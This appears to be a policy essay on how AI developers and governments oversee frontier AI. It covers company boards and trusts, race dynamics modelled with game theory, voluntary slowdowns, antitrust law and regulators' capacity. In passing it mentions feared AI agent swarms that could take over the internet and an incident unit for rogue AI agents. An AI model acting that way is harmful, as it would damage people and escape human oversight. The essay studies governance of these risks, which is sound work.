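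The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also said that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to the people most affected. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers rejected their account and cited the review.

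The two accounts agree more than they seem to. The directors had not found that a particular model was dangerous, so the crisis is not a clear case of a company overriding a safety warning for profit. But a board cannot oversee safety processes if it cannot trust what it hears about them. More employees might have stayed if the directors had published documents showing that Altman had misled them, or had first found a successor whom senior staff supported. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given employees strong reasons to leave.

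### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It initially held about 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

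State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI made commitments to those in Delaware and California to get them to accept the plan. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt a release, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

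These terms address some of what went wrong in 2023. Kolter has a right to information that the earlier directors often learned only by chance. The committee can block a single release without firing anyone, which staff and investors would probably find easier to accept. An attorney general who thinks the foundation is neglecting its mission can go to court, and nobody at OpenAI can prevent that by threatening to resign.

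However, the overseers are not very separate from the people they oversee. When the reorganisation took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the company, including Altman. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, counting Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, counts towards that number. He joined the foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026, and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

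In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gives the committee expertise that few directors have. The undertakings explicitly allow the committee to halt a release, but it is less clear whether its power to demand safeguards would extend to stopping a training run or the automated AI research that Christiano fears most.

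Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify, but so far they cannot judge the committee that way. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for releases to be delayed until safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Published accounts of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra do not attribute it to the committee. The Indian Express (2026) reports that when the three dismissed safety researchers wrote to the committee, the published reply came from the company's research leaders.

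### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove those directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust's share to four seats.

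The trust cannot itself halt a model or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it acts through the directors it elects, so it needs a majority that will vote as the trustees hope. It lacked one in early October 2026 because it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and an investors' representative. If the two groups had tied three to three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote.

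Anthropic rewrote its share structure for its stock-market listing in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
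| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust's majority is less secure than the table suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to the fourth director's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. The founders could therefore block a nominee they expected to vote against them, and they can choose the three directors the trust does not elect.

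The most serious doubt about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is who can overrule it. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, and so had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, concludes that under the new structure the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

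When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff objected and had to threaten to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over similar objections, Anthropic's founders and employees could, on this reading, simply vote. This is a weakness if they are wrong, but it also protects against misjudgement by the trustees, who choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

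Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, so they would lose no money if a delay cut the share price. But a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy management. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive.

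After Stubbs joined in October, the other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. thezvi calls Anthropic's trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, a leading safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. The present trustees depend more on what others tell them, and under Anthropic's scaling policy, executives inform the trust of decisions about models after making them.

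The trust's known achievements are its appointments to the board. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as well as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. The White House Accord also calls for a board committee. Nothing published shows that the trust has removed a director or that its directors have blocked a release. A trust could influence executives privately, but outsiders could not tell it apart from one that goes along with whatever management wants.

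### What the stock-market listing changed

Public investors gained very little control over Anthropic because they cannot outvote the trust or the founders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That should help the company accept a loss for the sake of safety. Supporters of the registration statement can also point out that it spreads power beyond one person. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the vote, so Dario Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him.

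Anthropic can come under financial pressure without a shareholder vote. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects revenue to keep growing, but a long halt would make the bills harder to pay. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and the value of the rest now depends on the public share price. Trustees who wanted a costly halt would need those employees to accept it.

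On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and not to bend to "either business or political pressure". Eleven days later he announced the delay to training Anthropic's next model. This is good evidence that a listed developer can slow down when its chief executive wants to, but it gives little indication of what would happen if he did not, which is when the trust would matter. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

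The trust could gain power later. The Standard reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. thezvi expects the trust to be running the company by then, but thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will be strongest after the period when its founders most feared a mistake.

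### Councils that can only advise

Many companies appoint outside experts who have no power over decisions. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI, including face recognition. The council had no power to overrule anyone at the company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member declined his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

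When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who was on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight specialists in subjects such as psychology and child development. The company said it remained responsible for its decisions. In January 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, the council's members unanimously opposed the planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the plan at first but reportedly shelved it indefinitely in March. The council's advice may have contributed, but staff and investors had also objected, so nobody outside the company can tell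 how much it mattered.

The clearest evidence that advisers can change a decision comes from Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019 its AI ethics board published a report advising against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

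Axon's advisers had no vote in the company, but they could publish their reasons, and their resignations embarrassed it. Axon could still change its position on face recognition, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras with the technology switched on. Advisers who must keep their advice confidential find it harder to explain their reasons publicly or to embarrass a company by resigning.

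## Why leaders who share the worry keep building

Chief executives have the authority that advisers and safety staff lack, and several of them say AI could be catastrophic. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their companies have released far more capable models since. The three men may not have meant what they signed, but two ordinary incentives could lead even sincere people to keep building.

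One reason these leaders keep building is that a developer bears only part of the harm it risks. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is bad for the world overall. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is about $5 billion and the release looks profitable. Courts can make a company pay for harm only until its money runs out, and they couldn't do even that after human extinction.

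The other incentive is competition, since a developer that slows down alone may lose the lead and make the world hardly any safer.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to race or slow down. Leading is worth 10. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading, and if only one races, it always leads. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both race, 9 per cent if only one slows and 4 per cent if both slow. In a catastrophe, each developer loses an amount *D*, whoever caused it. The table shows the average payoffs when *D* is 50.

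| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to a developer that races | Payoff to a developer that slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 5 − 5 = 0 | |
| One races, one slows | 9% | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 |
| Both slow | 4% | | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5.5 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 0 instead of −4.5 if the rival races. So both race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

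Greater fear changes the outcome only when *D* becomes much larger. Racing always gains a developer 5, because it turns a lost race into an even one, or an even one into a certain win. If the rival slows, racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only when *D* is below 100. If the rival races, it adds only 1 point and is worthwhile until *D* reaches 500. Both developers therefore race when *D* is below 100, and each slows regardless of the other when *D* is above 500.

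When *D* is between 100 and 500, each developer wants to slow if the other will and to race if the other won't. At *D* = 200, the payoff is −15 each if both race and −3 each if both slow, but they will keep racing if each expects the other to. Two executives can be sincerely frightened and race anyway, because neither has enough reason to trust the other. At *D* = 200, slowing makes sense once a developer thinks its rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to slow. Proof that a rival has slowed could therefore change an executive's decision when another warning would not.

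*D* includes only the developer's own loss. If the company would lose 50 in a catastrophe and everyone else would lose 5,000, an executive who considered only the company's loss would race, but would slow down alone if they also considered everyone else's.

### What the example leaves out

The result depends heavily on how much a developer reduces the risk by slowing alone, which is 1 percentage point in the example. If slowing alone cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent, a developer facing a racing rival would slow once *D* passed 125, not 500. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a harsher case, in which developers race however large the catastrophe would be. The two-developer example gives a similar result if slowing alone doesn't reduce the risk, because a developer with a racing rival then faces the same expected loss whether it races or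 slows. Both would still be better off if they slowed together.

In the example, a lone racer is also certain to lead, but a real developer that is a year ahead could slow for a few weeks and stay in front. Real companies can also slow a little, see whether their rivals follow and then decide again, which makes cooperation easier. But there are more than two of them, and a company that considers catastrophe very unlikely will race whatever the others do. Finally, the example treats all companies as equally safe leaders, which Anthropic's founders would dispute.

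### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of such races. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The probability that this AI succeeds is the winning team's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

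A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). When *μ* is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and his colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

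| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win in a crowded field. Reducing enmity helps in every case. Halving *e* would cut the risk from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams with no information about capabilities.

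Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a team that sees its lead is narrow takes few precautions. In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought at the time that AI researchers knew almost nothing about where they stood, because nobody could tell how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores with each release, and customers compare the models within hours.

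In the model, the dangerous information is about what rivals can build. Developers can still share information about their precautions, and they need it to trust one another. Embedded evaluators could report on a company's safeguards without revealing how far ahead it is.

Models of AI races also differ in who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his colleagues assume a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that ignored safety. An ordinary accident, such as a faulty product, may hurt mainly the company responsible, which gives it a reason to be careful. A catastrophe on the scale that Amodei and Altman have warned about would hurt everyone, so a careless developer would have much less reason to change than its rivals would like.

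### Joining the race to influence it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out the reasoning that led to Anthropic's founding. Several groups can build powerful AI, so one group's refusal would not prevent it, and the size of the risk depends on how they build it. A careful company at the frontier could develop safety methods for others to copy, attract people who want to work responsibly and tell the public what it learns. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

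One way a company can influence its competitors is through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic (2026) also takes some credit for the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after it published its own in September 2023. Anthropic's example may well have helped, but the British government had also asked developers to publish such policies before its AI summit that November.

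Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over other companies, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the effect would be weaker. They disagree about whether the extra influence justifies the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

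OpenAI began with a similar argument. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They helped found OpenAI that year, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies may have made the field more careful, but each also became another strong competitor.

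### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the pause would have covered release as well as development. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

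The company's explanation closely resembles the two-developer example. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case to put to other companies and governments. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. And a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards that later models would require, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

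The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now says the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

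A promise to be as careful as one's competitors is sensible for a developer whose *D* is between 100 and 500. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about all its competitors, and a single secretive one can withhold it. The change may also have made such cooperation harder, because a developer that doubts its rivals' promises has more reason to race. thezvi reports that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

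### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for one. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

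He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when many people signed an open letter calling for a pause, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training, but he proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Of these measures, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

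Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, but their leaders did not all endorse the same thing. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators in. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". He wanted an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

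Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, posted "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would not restrict internal use. Mark Zuckerberg was the least persuaded. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

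### What the developers did next

Developers then took several voluntary steps. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators in, but neither stopped competing. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and said they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four releases in Google's Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November.

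Anthropic went further by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, although small-scale research continues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was a real sacrifice, since six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

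When he announced the delay, Amodei also proposed legislation stricter than Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, whereas he wants the law to require about 60 to 90, a gap that Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. One explanation more generous than hypocrisy, illustrated by the two-developer example, is that a company loses much less by waiting when its rivals must wait too. Amodei also wants the authorities to be able to block training and internal use, as well as release, when a model poses an unacceptable risk.

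By early December the companies had announced no joint limit on how fast they would improve their models. Each delay so far has been the decision of a company acting alone.

### Is the race a reason or an excuse?

Leaders who say that competition binds them can point to how closely American developers follow one another, and to the difficulty of checking whether a rival has slowed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares this difficulty with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions, which other countries could not reliably detect, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

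Jacob Coxon and others suspect that leaders exaggerate the race to justify their speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than they seem. Amodei's estimates suggest that fear of China is a weak reason to refuse short delays. He thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead. Fear of China is a better reason to refuse a halt of several years. The rivals who could overtake Anthropic within weeks are mostly American, and Congress could bind all of them with one law.

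The New Indian Express describes a two-country model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leading country is willing to pause, but if it did, the country behind would race to catch up. In the model, this ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour might do more than the export controls that Amodei favours.

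Other critics think the leaders could stop but choose not to, or that they want rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that regulation would protect big developers from newcomers who cannot afford to comply. Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small firms but not a newcomer about to catch up.

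The pauses of 2026 show that leaders can stop for weeks. No one knows whether any of them could stop for a year, because none has tried. An executive who truly feels trapped should welcome a law that binds everyone, so support for specific, binding rules is some evidence of sincerity. Amodei does fairly well by this test, though a company can support a law that it expects never to pass. OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a reasonable view about who has the right to decide, but OpenAI could hold it and still slow down until governments act.

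### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists have slowed a competitive field before. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that could have led to bacteria that live in the human gut copying DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed that part of the work. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved genes from animal viruses.

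As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience showed the early fears were excessive.

The people who foresaw this danger ran laboratories, so they had the authority to stop their own experiments. They competed for discoveries and prizes, but not yet for large revenues. The American government paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money. Scientists could easily tell which experiments the pause covered and had a good idea of how to use the time, for example by developing bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Commercial genetic engineering had barely begun (Genentech, its leading company,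 was founded in 1976), so the pause never had to restrain firms with investors and products.

A general slowdown of AI would lack most of these advantages. A waiting period before a new model helps build its successor would be more like the 1974 pause, because it would cover one fairly well-defined activity and give researchers something to do in the meantime. Outsiders would still find it hard to check, and developers have far more money at stake than researchers did in 1974.

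### What antitrust law allows

American competition law could also make it risky for developers to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is one of the clearest violations. A joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Companies that break the law may have to pay three times the damage they caused, and executives can go to prison.

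Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

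Antitrust enforcers also have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. If competitors could agree to slow down whenever they said it was for the public good, they could also agree to hold back a technology that would help the public.

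Amodei wants the government to waive antitrust law for some forms of coordination. Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Both can be right, because they are talking about different steps. A company can slow down, publish its safety methods and admit evaluators on its own. Courts have also long protected companies' right to lobby together for a law. Legal trouble is most likely if companies agree on how fast to improve their models or when to release them. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, but its answer would not stop customers or smaller rivals from suing.

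A law that limited every frontier developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests one such law, which would require developers to use a fixed share of their computing power to serve customers and another for safety research, leaving less for making models more capable. The companies could keep earning money while they slowed down. If the share for customers were 100 per cent, the rule would amount to a pause.

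## Why governments lack people who understand the risk

To limit every frontier developer by law, governments would need officials who could write the law, check whether companies obeyed it and recognise a dangerous model. They employ few such people. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, written by campaigners against superintelligence for If Anyone Builds It, reports that policymakers in Washington often assume the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem.

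### Pay, hiring and conflicts of interest

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* records where people with new AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities take their first jobs. In 2011 industry and academia each hired about 41 per cent. By 2022 industry hired 71 per cent and academia 20 per cent. Governments hired only about 0.7 per cent of the 2021 graduates. They can recruit experienced people later, but must then compete with their current pay.

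Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance for technical staff. One technologist estimated that the best researchers at AI developers earn $5 million a year, about 25 times the American limit. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily make more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government.

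A researcher willing to take the pay cut faces other obstacles. The average federal hire took about 100 days in 2023. American law also bars officials from working on matters that affect a company if they own more than a small amount of its shares. Someone whose savings are in OpenAI shares, which are hard to sell, might have to stay out of decisions about the company she knows best. Without the rule, though, she could make herself richer by approving a model. Former Anthropic staff can sell their shares more easily, and officials who sell shares to avoid a conflict can usually postpone the tax.

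Experts also move between government and AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano was still in charge of AI safety at the institute's successor in July 2026, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Officials who hope for a job at a developer have a reason to treat it leniently, but banning such moves would shrink an already small pool of recruits. Longer waiting periods for officials who make decisions about a particular company would be a reasonable compromise, if governments paid them while they waited.

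### Three government bodies

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a body to test or supervise advanced models.

| Body | Size | What it can require | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Nothing from developers | Models to test before release, and fixes for flaws |
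| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | Nothing from developers | Models to test, under voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, 35 to 40 of them working on the most capable models | Documents, access to models and corrective measures, with fines for refusal | Cooperation over most testing before a model reaches the market |

Mint's *AI oversight* calls the British institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI. The extra £120 million came in the autumn budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the government will spend £40 million on a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

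The American centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute has more than three times as many people. A bill in the House would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The centre's budget understates what the government spends on understanding AI. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the spending package that funded the centre also set aside at least $55 million for AI measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

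The centre has also had problems that more money would not have prevented. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. It has since added "Super Intelligence" to the centre's name and asked its officials to report informally to the White House (Associated Press, 2026, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*). Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders cannot tell who is right while the centre's assessments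 remain unpublished.

The EU's AI Office has far more legal power. It can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people, about four times the current number. The EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit responsible for this supervision had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but has not worked directly on AI safety.

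The office began to use its powers within a month of gaining them. In late August, it sent two sets of formal questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, monitoring and outside evaluation, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Fines would be a bigger step, because the United States might retaliate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

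The British institute has the expertise that the EU is short of, but it cannot compel developers to cooperate as the EU can. An agreement to share test results could help both, though developers might give the institute less access if they expected its findings to lead to EU fines.

### The models that Washington took offline

In June 2026, the American government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the public, even though the government's testing centre had no authority to stop them. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that legislators from both parties questioned the controls' legal basis and that one of Anthropic's business customers sued.

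The centre had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless found that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which it describes as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and business leaders. More testers would not have changed this unless officials had to consult them. A law could require the government to obtain the centre's written assessment before halting a model or allowing its return. Officials would then have to know the centre's advice, even if they rejected it.

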